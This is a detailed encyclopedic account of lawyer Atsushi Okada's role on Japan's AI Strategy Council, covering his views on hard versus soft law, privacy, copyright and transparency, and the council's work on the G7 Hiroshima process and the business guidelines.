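# Atsushi Okada on Japan's AI Strategy Council, 2023 to 2026

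## Okada, the AI Strategy Council and how its minutes record speakers

Atsushi Okada (岡田淳) is a partner at the Tokyo law firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto. In May 2023 he became one of eight outside experts on the AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議), a panel the Japanese government convened to advise it on artificial intelligence. The government was responding to the rise of generative AI, which produces text or images on request. ChatGPT was spreading fast, and Jiji Press, in *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023), reported worries about privacy, copyright infringement and false information when Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the council on 9 May. Kishida said much would depend on whether the government could keep up with the speed of the field. The council first met on 11 May.

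Okada also joined the expert council of a working group on behavioural objectives at the AI Governance Association, a Japanese industry group, in January 2024, according to Mori Hamada & Matsumoto's *Atsushi Okada becomes a member of the Council of Experts* (2024). Okada sits on the larger government panel that first met in September 2025 as well. The attendance list in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第４回）議事概要* (2026) lists Okada, as a partner of the firm, at the panel's April 2026 meeting.

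### One lawyer, four academics, three executives

The Japanese Cabinet Office's official member list, *AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿*, gives the eight members' names and posts. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher and professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired the council. Yoshihiro Kawahara came from the same engineering school. Arisa Ema, also at the University of Tokyo, works on the ethics and governance of AI, and Shinichi Yamaguchi of the International University of Japan studies misinformation. The three executives were Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Research, Kunihiro Tanaka of the data-centre company Sakura Internet and Yohei Sadoshima of Cork, an agency for manga artists and novelists. Okada was the only practising lawyer.

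The Cabinet Office of Japan's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) records that Kishida thanked the members at the first meeting for their knowledge of research, business, law and ethics, so the government evidently counted law among the fields it needed. Japan already had statutes on privacy and copyright, two of the main public worries, and the council needed a lawyer who knew how far they reached before anyone could sensibly propose a new one.

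The council advised ministers, who made the decisions. The ministers for science and technology, digital affairs, cybersecurity, internal affairs, education and the economy took part in the first meeting, some through deputies, and Kishida's aide Hideki Murai moderated. Murai also led the AI Strategy Team, a group of ministry officials who prepared and carried out the council's work. The team met far more often than the council. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *第7回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023) covers the team's seventh meeting, on 12 June 2023, when the council had met twice. Officials from the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency, the privacy regulator and the ministries of internal affairs, foreign affairs, education and the economy took part, and the police and the justice ministry observed.

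On 11 May, Kishida instructed this team to work quickly and closely across ministries, under Murai, to get the most out of AI and deal with its risks. The experts' work would go into the government's innovation strategy, its annual economic policy outline (which Jiji Press' *AI戦略会議が初会合 岸田首相「可能性とリスクに対応」* (2023) noted was due the following month) and international rule-making, where Japan held the G7 presidency that year. Kishida said that each country was looking for a balance between promoting and regulating AI that suited its own circumstances.

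### Fourteen meetings

The council met fourteen times between May 2023 and June 2025. Okada's name is on the attendance list every time.

| Meeting | Date | Main subject | Okada |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 May 2023 | Main issues raised by AI | Present |
| 2 | 26 May 2023 | Interim Issue Summary on AI's risks, use and development | Present |
| 3 | 26 June 2023 | Ministries' work on AI; G7 talks on generative AI | Present |
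| 4 | 4 August 2023 | G7 talks; Japan's capacity to develop AI | Present |
| 5 | 8 September 2023 | G7 talks; outline of merged guidelines for business | Present |
| 6 | 7 November 2023 | G7 talks; compliance with the guidelines; training data; skills | Present |
| 7 | 21 December 2023 | Outcome of the G7 talks; draft business guidelines | Present |
| 8 | 19 April 2024 | Approval of the business guidelines, version 1.0 | Listed (by circulation) |
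| 9 | 22 May 2024 | AI strategy; approach to AI regulation | Present |
| 10 | 19 July 2024 | Creation of the AI law study group | Listed (by circulation) |
| 11 | 2 August 2024 | First joint meeting with the study group | Present |
| 12 | 26 December 2024 | Draft interim report on AI law (joint) | Present |
| 13 | 4 February 2025 | Interim report after public consultation (joint) | Present |
| 14 | 2 June 2025 | The new AI Promotion Act and next steps | Present |

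Ema, Kitano, Sadoshima, Tanaka and Yamaguchi each missed at least one meeting. But perfect attendance did not necessarily involve much discussion. Meetings 8 and 10 were conducted in writing, and the Cabinet Office of Japan's *第８回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024) and *第10回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024) each contain only one line of substance, which records that the members adopted the text as drafted. The in-person meetings were often very short. The first lasted forty minutes and the seventh twenty-five, and with a prime minister and several ministers also present, each expert had a few minutes at most.

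Two other people called Okada appear in these records, and they are easy to confuse with Atsushi Okada in English summaries that give only the surname. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *「ＡＩ制度研究会」の設置について（案）* (2024), the founding paper of the AI law study group, lists Ryutaro Okada (岡田隆太朗), of the Japan Deep Learning Association, as a member. That group met jointly with the council in August 2024, so the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) lists both Ryutaro and Atsushi. Yosuke Okada (岡田陽介), chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, joined the 2025 panel, and the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回） 議事概要* (2025) lists him and Atsushi on adjacent lines.

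### Who said what

The Cabinet Office published summary minutes (議事要旨) of the meetings, but it is hard to trace a single member's views in them. Ministers' remarks appear under the ministers' names. The experts' opinions follow as unattributed bullet points, and in the early minutes nothing marks where one speaker stops and the next begins.

Some of the discussion is missing from the minutes. After the one-hour second meeting, the experts stayed on alone for two more hours and settled the wording of the Interim Issue Summary. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *第2回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) gives the outcome of that drafting session but none of the argument, although one would expect a lawyer to matter most in drafting. For June 2023, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *第3回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) marks four papers as unpublished and records only that a debate on the G7 talks took place. In August, officials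 left out the members' opinions on the same talks as non-public, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's *第4回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). At the end of that meeting, Murai admitted that the council had not talked through the details of domestic rules, which were Okada's subject, and proposed informal conversations with small groups of members instead.

Later minutes from the Cabinet Office of Japan are a little better, but they still do not name the speakers, except for Matsuo's remarks as chair. *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024) lists opinions as anonymously as before. *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025) puts all of them under a single heading, "member". Only *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) gives each speaker a separate "member" heading, which shows where each speech begins and ends.

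Any remark attributed to Okada therefore needs evidence. The best evidence is a short paper on regulating generative AI that Okada signed and submitted to the second meeting. A remark with no named speaker is a *matched remark* if it corresponds to that paper in content and wording. It is a *probable remark* if the only evidence is the order of speaking, the subject or the vocabulary, which makes the attribution less certain.

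Speaking order helps identify members at the first meeting but is a poor guide after that. The member list is in Japanese syllabary order, with Ema first and Okada second, and members seem to have spoken in that order at the first meeting, with Matsuo last. The sixth speaker mentioned having taken a company public eighteen years before, which fits Tanaka, sixth on the list excluding the chair. The next speaker talked about fake images and opinion manipulation, which is Yamaguchi's field. By September the order had roughly reversed. In the Cabinet Office of Japan's *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), a speaker concerned with disinformation opens, and one with contacts at the Council of Europe and other international bodies, very probably Ema, comes near the end. The order changed again in the Cabinet Office's *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), where the first opinion is about auditing and certification. In the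 Cabinet Office's *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), the first speaker begins with how the guidelines are built.

Until August 2024, a remark that sounded like a lawyer's was probably Okada's. After that, legal vocabulary is little help in identifying him, because the study group brought in two more practising lawyers, Keiji Tonomura and Shinnosuke Fukuoka, and at least one law professor. Any of them might have made such a remark at a joint meeting.

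### Tracing one remark

The most important attribution for the early council concerns hard law and soft law. *Hard law* is binding legislation, while *soft law* covers guidelines, standards and voluntary codes. Soft law has no legal force, though companies may have good commercial reasons to follow it.

On 11 May an unnamed speaker told the council that arguing over a simple choice between regulating AI by hard law and not doing so was becoming unproductive. On 26 May an unnamed speaker said much the same about the choice between hard law and soft law, in nearly the same Japanese words (a "simple either-or" argument that "lacks productivity"), and added that this was "as I said last time". The 26 May remarks closely follow Okada's signed paper, which the Cabinet Office of Japan lists among that day's documents, so Okada was the speaker on 26 May and, given the reference to last time, on 11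 May too. The order of speaking is consistent with this, since both remarks come second, after an opening speaker whose themes fit Ema.

This is hard to explain as two members happening to share a view. Others also talked about regulation at the first meeting. The third speaker, Kawahara judging by the order, wanted soft law as far as possible, and the fourth reported that experts abroad were discussing responsible development instead of hard-law regulation. The speaker on 26 May claimed to have objected to the either-or framing before, but neither of these two speakers had.

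It is less certain how much of the surrounding text is also Okada's, because the early minutes do not mark breaks between speakers. Two more bullet points follow the hard-law remark before the subject clearly changes to ChatGPT's popularity in Japan. One is a complaint that the law fails to regulate some things that need it while keeping rules it could drop, and the other is a call to separate what is peculiar to AI from what is not. Both closely resemble parts of the 26 May passage. The three points are very probably a single statement.

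### What Okada told the first meeting

Okada argued that hard law need not hold back innovation if its content is right. He said reasonable rules aimed at serious risks, such as grave human rights violations, threats to national security or interference in democracy, can make business more predictable for companies and may also benefit individuals and the owners of creative content. No one else whose opinion the Cabinet Office recorded that day argued that binding rules could be good for companies.

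Okada thought it just as mistaken to suppose that passing a law would solve everything. With technology and society changing constantly, Okada said, the attempt to settle in detail what is and is not allowed seemed to be reaching its limits. That approach is *rule-based* regulation, which spells out exactly what is required, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. Okada said *principle-based* regulation would probably grow. It sets an aim, such as driving with due care, and leaves the regulated party to work out how to meet it. Companies would then have to weigh many factors and judge risks for themselves. Okada called this *seme no gabanansu*, roughly "governance on the offensive", and thought it was how things ought to be.

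These two arguments conflict somewhat. A company can check whether it is obeying a specific rule, such as a speed limit, but it learns for certain that it has breached a duty of care only when a regulator or court finds against it. If predictability is the benefit of regulation, principles provide less of it than rules do, at least until regulators explain how they interpret the principles. Okada had only a few minutes on 11 May and did not address this.

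Okada was prepared to give up some precision because Japanese statutes, on this account, tend to define the conditions under which they apply so finely and explicitly that they cannot keep up with events. Conduct that ought to be regulated escapes regulation, and harmless conduct stays restricted. Okada added that in some areas of law, old rules and interpretations that nobody could disown had piled up until the result looked odd by international standards. Okada called this "Galapagos", a word Japanese speakers use for things that have evolved in isolation from the rest of the world. Okada did not name a particular statute.

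Okada's last point was that the council should calmly work out which problems are specific to AI and which are general, rather than ask whether to regulate everything connected with AI as a whole. He said generative AI had become a buzzword, and that lawmakers should have taken up many of the problems people attached to it before AI arrived in earnest. The final speaker, Matsuo judging by the speaking order, also warned against regulating blindly and wanted the council to establish what was specific to AI.

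## Okada's May 2023 paper on regulating generative AI

Okada wrote a three-page paper on the legal side of generative AI for the council's second meeting, on 26 May 2023. The Cabinet Office published it with Okada's name in the title. Okada went through most of it aloud at the meeting. The remarks in the Cabinet Office's minutes that match the paper add some detail and leave a few things out.

Most of the paper consists of questions. Okada recommended few measures outright, and the firmest statements are about how to go about regulating.

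### When to regulate

Okada began with the point that had ended the 11 May remarks, that problems specific to AI need to be separated from general ones. A swindler who drafts letters with a chatbot, for instance, is still committing ordinary fraud. The next step was to check whether existing laws, guidelines and institutions could deal with a problem. The government should consider something new only if they could not. Okada opposed unnecessary regulation and government surveillance, but wrote that proper regulation was needed where there was a real need for it.

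Okada again rejected an either-or choice between hard and soft law and, for the reasons he gave on 11 May, wanted the council to keep hard law available. This time he also argued for soft law, because rules in a fast-moving field go out of date quickly and can hold back innovation, whereas the government could update soft law as the technology and its uses changed. He did not specify in the paper which risks might justify a statute, and he left out the examples he had given at the first meeting.

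Other members were warier of legislation. One speaker on 26 May, very probably Yamaguchi because the remarks focus on disinformation, told the council not to start by assuming that strong legal regulation was needed, and favoured the least regulation that would contain the harms. Strict laws, the speaker argued, obstruct legitimate activity while misuse continues where it is harder to see. The speaker instead wanted the authorities to apply existing law as strictly as they could, encourage the industry to regulate itself and keep a standing body ready to discuss new risks.

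The opening speaker, probably Ema, wanted to build on the existing guidelines. These were written with AI that recognises or predicts things in mind, so they concentrated on fairness, privacy and human oversight. Chatbots also raise questions about emotional manipulation and dependence, which the speaker wanted the council to discuss adding. A speaker on research, probably Kawahara, who had apparently favoured soft law at the first meeting, pointed out that technology could deal with some of the downsides.

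Okada's and Yamaguchi's views were more similar than they sound. Both would have tried existing law first and worried about driving misuse out of sight. Unlike Okada, Yamaguchi started with a presumption against strong new laws.

### Seven questions for any new rule

If the government did decide to regulate, Okada wanted it to consider seven questions in light of the risk it was trying to address.

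1. Does existing law cover the problem, or does it need a special law for AI? Okada told the council that this was connected to whether the problem was specific to AI. A defamatory article is defamatory whoever or whatever wrote it, whereas a duty to test a model before releasing it has no obvious home in older statutes.
2. Under a risk-based approach, where strictness rises with risk, which AI is "high risk"? At the meeting Okada asked for concrete categories. These are hard to draw for a general chatbot, which may help one person with a poem and the next with a diagnosis.
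3. Who has to comply? Okada separated developers, providers and users. The developer is usually the only one who knows what went into the training data, but often only the user knows what the output is for.
4. How should the law combine detailed rules with principles? Speaking to the council, Okada added "goal-based" regulation, which fixes the result and leaves the method open.
5. How can the law get companies to govern themselves, beyond simply requiring or forbidding particular acts? Okada thought lawmakers should not be too attached to regulating conduct. But he conceded at the meeting that they would have to find a way to make voluntary governance effective.
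6. Does the rule fit with international rule-making, including regulatory methods and technical standards? If it does not, a company selling the same system in several countries may face conflicting demands.
7. How will the state enforce it? In the paper this includes applying Japanese law to foreign companies and finding a way to enforce it against them, a point missing from the minutes. It mattered a great deal in 2023, because ChatGPT came from an American company. A rule that Japan could enforce only against Japanese firms would have handicapped them and left much of the risk where it was.

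In the paper, Okada did not answer any of the seven questions or say that Japan needed an AI statute. The list would have been as useful to someone drafting such a statute as to an opponent who wanted to show how much the statute would have to settle.

### Transparency and "made with AI" labels

Okada disliked discussing regulation in the abstract. He wanted the council to start from correct technical knowledge and how companies behave, and to consider each policy's practical effects. He gave transparency as an example, because he thought it was hard to decide how much to require and in which situations.

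Okada wrote that publishing algorithms was generally difficult because of trade secrets and because the information could help people misuse a system. He also had doubts about a duty to label content "made with AI". It is hard to detect AI content that someone passes off as their own, so a labelling duty might only lead people to hide their use of AI. People also mix AI material with other material, and Okada expected that after enough mixing nobody would be able to separate the two or trace the source of a passage or image.

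The minutes contain a longer passage on transparency, placed between Okada's remarks on copyright and the next speaker's on research. It is very probably Okada's too, since it uses the phrase "made with AI" and gives the same two reasons against publishing algorithms. The speaker said that terms of use between businesses sometimes already cover whether a party must disclose its use of AI, and that whether the government should also regulate this was an open question.

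The passage then compares AI with Japan's law on the transparency of digital platforms, which the speaker described as a recent example of co-regulation, where the state sets a framework and leaves companies part of the work of meeting it. The law covers a limited set of companies and requires them to disclose the main factors that determine their rankings. The speaker thought this a useful model but doubted how much it would achieve for AI. A shop on an online marketplace can act on knowing that price and customer reviews decide its ranking. A list of the main factors behind a chatbot's answer would be much harder to write, and it is not obvious how a reader would use it. The speaker also asked how open companies should be about the training data they collect, which later became the main issue in copyright.

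One speaker, apparently Yamaguchi, again judging by the subject, was keener on labels and wanted online platforms to develop verification technology, label content and share the tools with fact-checkers and the media. Reliable detection would address Okada's worry about people hiding their use of AI, but it would help less with a text that a person and a chatbot had taken turns rewriting.

### Deregulation and privacy

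Okada included a short section on deregulation. He wrote that Japan needed to let companies pursue new business opportunities as well as control risks, and that existing rules could deter them. He asked for quicker and more usable deregulation procedures, but did not name a procedure or rule that was causing trouble.

The privacy section is much more specific. Okada suspected that the Act on the Protection of Personal Information had become rigid, and gave three examples.

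The first was consent. A company generally needs a person's consent before passing their personal data to a third party, and Okada objected to how uniformly this rule applies. Lawyers had been reaching sensible results by interpreting its terms flexibly. For example, information outside a database may not count as "personal data", and storing data with a cloud company may not count as "provision". Lawyers could also treat a transfer as "entrustment" to a contractor, or read "consent" loosely. Okada asked whether this approach had reached its limits. There is a good argument for changing the consent rule if it gives reasonable results only when lawyers work around it.

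Okada's second example was sensitive information in public sources. The law restricts the collection of details such as medical histories, but a developer that gathers text from the web will collect some unintentionally and has no practical way to ask everyone concerned for permission.

The third was false personal information in a chatbot's output. At the meeting Okada said that one could treat this as a privacy problem or as something closer to fake news. The choice affects the remedy, since a false claim about a named person may call for correction or deletion, while large numbers of false claims about public events need something else.

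To fill the gaps, Okada asked whether principles could do what detailed rules did not, and listed four candidates:

- accuracy
- minimisation, which means using no more data than the purpose needs
- data protection by design and by default, which means building privacy into a system and making the protective setting the standard one
- privacy impact assessments, in which a company examines the risks of a project to people's privacy

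Okada warned that deciding which problems belonged in the privacy law would require care, and that any amendment would also affect businesses that had nothing to do with AI.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, amended the personal information protection law on 10 July 2026. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026) reported that the bill relaxed limits on using personal data for AI development and strengthened safeguards against misuse. Under the main exception, companies can collect personal data and pass it on without consent for compiling statistics and similar purposes. The lawyer Masayuki Watanabe (渡邉雅之, 2026) discusses AI under the same exception in *令和8年改正個人情報保護法*. In a newsletter on the Diet debates, Watanabe called this exception the most contested part of the bill, because it extends to medical histories together with names and addresses.

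This partly addresses Okada's first two complaints, at least for those purposes. The third seems to remain open, because none of the eleven chapters in Watanabe's guide to the amendment is about false personal data in AI outputs. The amendment resulted from a regular three-year review of the privacy law, so its overlap with Okada's paper is not evidence that the paper influenced it.

The amendment is also relevant to Okada's question about enforcement. PwC's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) says that the amendment introduces administrative fines, and that the law applies to foreign companies that handle information about people in Japan when selling goods or services there. The information-law scholar Katsuya Uga, interviewed in BUSINESS LAWYERS' *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), said foreign observers describe Japanese laws as toothless. The privacy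 regulator had issued one emergency order in twenty years. Uga welcomed the lower threshold for orders, but thought the regulator should not have to issue a recommendation first.

Most of the amendment takes effect within two years of 17 July 2026, and parts on 17 January 2027. Much of the detail was still undecided in late August, when the Personal Information Protection Commission circulated *資料1 個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について* (2026), a draft outline of what the orders and rules would have to cover.

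### Copyright

Japan has an unusually permissive copyright rule for machine learning. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which a Cabinet Office of Japan document traces to a 2018 amendment, lets people use a work without permission if their purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. Reading a novel is enjoyment in this sense, but extracting statistical patterns from a million novels is not. The use must not go beyond what is necessary or unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. The exception covers training but not outputs. Watanabe explains in seminar slides that an output can still infringe if it resembles an existing work and derives from it.

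Okada thought the law's basic design struck a reasonable balance between innovation and the protection of rights, but he questioned whether the law was having its intended effect. People called Japan a "machine learning paradise", yet its AI industry lagged. He asked whether the law was merely helping foreign AI companies while Japan's content industries suffered.

He offered no figures for this. Copyright is also territorial, so a company that copies Japanese comics onto servers in California is mainly subject to American law. The Japanese exception therefore probably helped foreign developers less than claimed.

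Another speaker on 26 May, probably Sadoshima given the references to manga and novels, also found the current law well balanced and feared foreign AI companies. Okada was concerned that the exception gave too much away to outsiders, but this speaker thought Japanese developers might be too considerate towards creators to use it to train on their work. Foreign companies would then be first to exploit the strengths of Japanese content.

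Okada also asked whether guidelines should clarify the existing law to prevent abuse. He was cautious about this because courts make the final decision and it is unwise to rely on guidelines whose status is unclear. The last question was whether Japan should set up a system to pay content owners, separately from any finding of infringement. Okada doubted that such a system belonged in copyright law and pointed to problems with existing compensation schemes. He told the council that he did not favour introducing these payments immediately but saw no harm in discussing them.

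Okada later gave opinions on AI and copyright to a legal subcommittee at the Agency for Cultural Affairs, according to Mori Hamada & Matsumoto's *Atsushi Okada states his opinions regarding policy on copyright and AI* (2023). National Law Review's *Japanese Government Identified Issues Related to AI and Copyrights* (2023) reported that the subcommittee discussed the subject in July and September. In December the agency still listed two questions: whether the copyright exception protects a developer who trains on pirated copies, and whether it protects one who gets around a technical block on copying for training.

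The agency completed its guidance in March 2024. During the consultation, a submission on Meiji University's website raised much the same objection to guidelines as Okada had. It argued that courts should interpret Article 30-4 in real disputes, and asked the agency to make clear that its draft was not an officially approved interpretation.

By October 2025 Okada had a more definite view. According to the minutes of a Japanese Cabinet Office study group on intellectual property and AI, of which he was a member, he said that however finely lawyers interpreted the exception, rights holders could not enforce their claims while training remained a black box. He said outsiders should be able to find out whether a developer had used pirated copies and whether it respected robots.txt, the file websites use to tell automated collectors what to leave alone. Disclosure was all the more useful, he said,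 because neither practice is automatically illegal under Japanese copyright law. He suggested studying a system in which false disclosure would count against a company.

Okada was still not asking for binding rules immediately, but he wanted the government to work out possible designs for them in case the situation got worse. He had become firmer on payments, arguing that a law forcing developers to pay was neither realistic nor reasonable for the time being and that contracts were a better approach.

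The government addressed disclosure in a voluntary code. Okada was supporting an existing plan, since the head of the secretariat had opened the October meeting by saying it was considering such guidelines. According to Watanabe, the consultation drew 2,161 comments, with some rights holders asking for penalties and some developers objecting that they could not trace individual web addresses. The government adopted the code on 25 August 2026 and left Article 30-4 unchanged.

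In *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*, Kanehiro Akinai (春夏冬かねひろ, 2026) describes how the intellectual property code for generative AI works. Companies that accept the code publish an outline of their models, training data and web crawlers. They also answer inquiries about whether particular web addresses were in the training data, both from rights holders who are taking or preparing legal action and from users whose AI output resembles someone else's work. A company may decline any of this if it explains why. The code is not binding, and it also covers foreign companies that serve Japan.

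Five companies filed on the first day, 26 October. Google published the outline but declined both kinds of inquiry, saying that its models do not store the original data or addresses and that answering could expose trade secrets. The Japanese company ABEJA declined them too, because it does not hold the addresses. SB Intuitions agreed to answer as far as it judged reasonable. The Cabinet Office does not check the filings, so rights holders, customers or journalists would have to find any false statements.

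## The council's list of risks, the Hiroshima AI Process and the business guidelines

Okada's paper was one of six that members brought to the council's second meeting on 26 May 2023. By the end of that evening, all eight members had agreed on a joint document, the Interim Issue Summary (AIに関する暫定的な論点整理), which the Cabinet Office of Japan published under their names. It advises the government on the risks, use and development of AI in Japan. The members wrote that the field was so new that neither experts nor officials knew more than anyone else.

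### Seven risks

The members listed seven risks and suggested a first response to each.

| Risk | What worried the members | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data | A conversation tells a chatbot's operator more about someone's interests than search keywords do | Developers and providers disclose how they handle data |
| Easier and more sophisticated crime | Cloned voices in telephone fraud; instructions for making weapons or drugs | Existing criminal law; research on blocking harmful answers |
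| Disinformation | Anyone can make convincing fakes and use them to disrupt an election | Existing law on defamation and obstruction of business; detection tools |
| Cyberattacks | Malicious emails that security tools miss; attacks on AI systems themselves | Government collects cases and issues warnings; AI for defence |
| Education | Pupils use AI for homework, which spoils assessment and may weaken creativity | Education ministry guidelines, due before the summer |
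| Copyright infringement | More infringements than creators can pursue | Explain current law, then have experts work through the unclear points |
| Unemployment | AI takes over work, including creative and professional work | Study the effects on jobs; retrain workers |

The council's members also thought Japan ran a risk by not using AI. The country already spent far more on foreign digital services than it earned from its own, and they feared that this gap would widen, that foreign suppliers might cut off service and that Japanese productivity would fall behind.

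For most of the seven risks, the members wanted the government first to get developers and providers to obey existing laws and guidelines, and to consider new measures only where those fell short. They thought new measures should avoid excess, make business more predictable and leave room for change. They also hoped that technology would solve some of the problems it had caused, as spam filters had done for email.

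Starting with existing law makes sense for fraud, since the Penal Code applies whether a swindler clones a grandson's voice or imitates it. It helps less with unemployment, where there is no obvious law to enforce. On personal data, the members said it might be difficult in practice to check whether a developer was strictly following the rules on camera images or anything similar.

### Overlap with Okada's paper

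Okada and the council both started from existing law and rejected a simple choice between hard law and soft law. Both wanted predictability for business, treated developers, providers and users separately, and cared about consistency with other countries' rules.

But they used predictability differently. In Okada's paper, it is a reason to keep statutes available, because companies know where they stand under a well-designed one. The council asked for predictability in any response, whether binding or not, to a gap in the law. That is easier for everyone to accept, but it leaves out what was unusual about Okada's position.

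The council left out several of Okada's other points. It did not mention payments to rights holders, slow deregulation or the rigid consent rule in privacy law. It also did not discuss how Japan could apply its law to foreign companies and enforce it against them, although it did suggest that the government consider approaching the main developers directly about transparency. Okada thought AI-generated content was hard to detect. The council was more hopeful, which put it closer to Yamaguchi's view, and it wanted to encourage software that could identify such content.

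The overlap between Okada's paper and the final text does not prove that he influenced it. According to the Cabinet Office of Japan, a draft already existed when the meeting opened, and Matsuo said it drew on the members' opinions and concerns. Okada's paper may have influenced the final text, but the draft may equally have influenced his paper, or both may have come from earlier conversations. Some of the ideas were also circulating more widely. The council reported that people in Europe and the United States wanted to rely on existing law where possible and avoid "unnecessary and excessive" regulation or surveillance, and Okada used almost the same phrase.

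The members then revised the draft in their private session, and the minutes do not record who proposed what. Kitano, one of the eight members, attended only that session, so he may have changed the text without the minutes showing it.

The sentence on hard and soft law is the most likely to have come from Okada. He had made the point on 11 May, two weeks before the draft came to the council, and no other member is recorded as having done so. But an official or another member could have added it.

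### The G7 talks

In May 2023 the G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, launched talks on generative AI called the Hiroshima AI Process and asked for results by the end of the year. The first working group met on 30 May, four days after the council finished its summary. According to the Cabinet Office of Japan, internal affairs minister Takeaki Matsumoto told the council in June that Japan had given the other governments the gist of the summary at that meeting as a basis for discussion. Japan then sent them a questionnaire about their positions on generative AI, and had to prepare its own answers.

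The council discussed the G7 talks on 26 June, when its papers included a draft of those answers, and again on 4 August. The government withheld what was said in both discussions, so Okada's views on the Hiroshima process at this stage are unknown.

This gap is significant because the August discussion contributed to the negotiations. At the end of that meeting, Murai said officials would use the members' opinions to write a Japanese proposal for the G7's interim report. According to the Cabinet Office of Japan, he told the council in September that the G7 had agreed on the outline of principles for AI developers, based on the proposal the council had discussed.

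The rest of the negotiations went quickly:

- On 7 September, G7 ministers agreed to work towards international principles for everyone involved with AI and a code of conduct for developers.
- On 30 October, the G7 leaders issued a statement welcoming the first principles, which were for developers, and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI.
- On 1 December, digital ministers agreed on a "comprehensive policy framework", which brought the year's results together, and a plan for further work. A government briefing paper from that month gives both as the process's results for 2023.

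The new principles covered some of the council's concerns more fully than others. In November one member, probably Yamaguchi given the subject, complained that they contained almost nothing on disinformation, the third risk on the council's list.

On 21 December Kishida thanked the council for sorting out difficult issues quickly and giving the Hiroshima process its "compass", according to the Cabinet Office of Japan. The praise had some basis, since the summary had reached the other G7 governments before their talks had properly begun. But he was thanking all eight members, and prime ministers are usually generous on such occasions.

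### Token AI

The published half of the August meeting was about spending. One speaker supported public money for developing and using AI, but warned against *nanchatte AI*, roughly "AI in name only". The speaker said that if the state began to support products with only a little AI added, there would be no end to it, and that the government should test the effects of its policies and concentrate the money where it worked. The speaker also thought that Japan's competitiveness in AI depended on factors outside AI, such as whether people could take risks with new businesses and whether children grew up familiar with digital technology.

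Okada probably made this remark. In the minutes from the Cabinet Office of Japan, it comes second, after a remark by someone interested in human rights and governance research, very likely Ema, and before one by someone interested in how researchers move between institutions, very likely Kawahara. Okada has the same place on the member list, and the later speakers' subjects also fit the list. The emphasis on policy effects also recalls the May paper. But the remark has no legal content, and another member made a similar point later in the meeting, telling ministries not to put forward second-rate projects just because they could also count as AI. Without the speaking order, there would be little reason to attribute the remark to Okada.

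### Merging the guidelines

The council had also suggested revising Japan's existing AI guidelines, and the government asked two ministries to do it. The ministry of internal affairs (総務省) had published guidelines for AI development in 2017 and for AI use in 2019, and the economy ministry (経済産業省) had published its own on governance. A company that built a system and also sold it might have had to consult all three. The ministries began work on a single set to replace them, the AI Guidelines for Business (AI事業者ガイドライン), and showed the council an outline on 8 September.

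One speaker that day welcomed having a single, clear document. Since the guidelines would have no legal force, the speaker said, the government needed to find ways to get as many companies as possible to use them. The speaker sympathised with the drafters, because the older texts had such different histories, and gave two pieces of advice.

The first was not to be too bound by those texts. Preserving everything in them would produce a confusing, repetitive patchwork, and the new guidelines should be as short as the subject allowed. The second was to take account of international work published since the older guidelines, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide to identifying and managing AI's risks. Otherwise Japan might end up with a "Galapagos" document that would be less useful to companies competing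 abroad.

Okada probably said this. The speaker reasons from the guidelines' legal status and seems to know what drafting them involves. In May, Okada had used "Galapagos" to criticise Japanese law. Five of the seven sets of opinions fit other members well, which leaves Okada and Kawahara for the remaining two.

However, the speaking order is evidence against attributing this remark to Okada. Members spoke in roughly the reverse of the list, and a strict reversal would give this remark to Kawahara and the next one to Okada. The next speaker had just presented an application of AI at a conference in France, which sounds more like the engineering professor, but also asked what the state would do if a company failed in its responsibilities, which a lawyer might easily have asked. "Galapagos" is also a common word in Japanese, so the attribution depends mainly on the legal content.

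Other members had different priorities for the guidelines. Yamaguchi, judging by the subject, wanted checklists for different kinds of user and a standard list of what companies should disclose. The Japanese office of a foreign company could use such a list to show its headquarters that the government was asking for the disclosures. Someone who was probably Sadoshima wanted simple assurances that particular uses were acceptable, because people in some industries feared a public backlash if they admitted using AI. Ema, again judging by the subject, wanted the council to discuss who would check that companies followed the guidelines.

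The December draft met several of these requests. According to the ministries' summary, it has a concise main text, a detailed appendix and a checklist. The main text has a common section, then separate sections for developers, providers and business users, and it refers developers of advanced AI to the Hiroshima code. Version 1.0 also came with a list of foreign guidelines, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan. The September speaker had asked for something close to this, but officials were already trying to align the guidelines with the G7 talks and may not have needed persuading.

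At the December meeting, the first speaker called the resulting document bulky and asked the government to think hard about how to guide companies in using it. The speaker praised its division into a main text and an appendix, which made the appendix easy to update, and urged the government to keep updating it. This speaker too was probably Okada, since the topics raised by the other six speakers fit the other six members, not counting Matsuo, who chaired the meeting.

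### Getting companies to follow the rules

Ema's question about who would do the checking came up again on 7 November, when officials presented a plan to study how to make developers follow the code and the guidelines. They mentioned certification by independent bodies and external audits. The first opinion in the Cabinet Office minutes is a long and rather sceptical response to the plan.

The speaker thought it very important for companies to make their governance visible, within reason. A good system would protect people's rights and could help companies compete. But certification had a mixed record. Recent incidents at some companies with the Privacy Mark, a Japanese certificate for handling personal information properly, had raised doubts about the mark's value.

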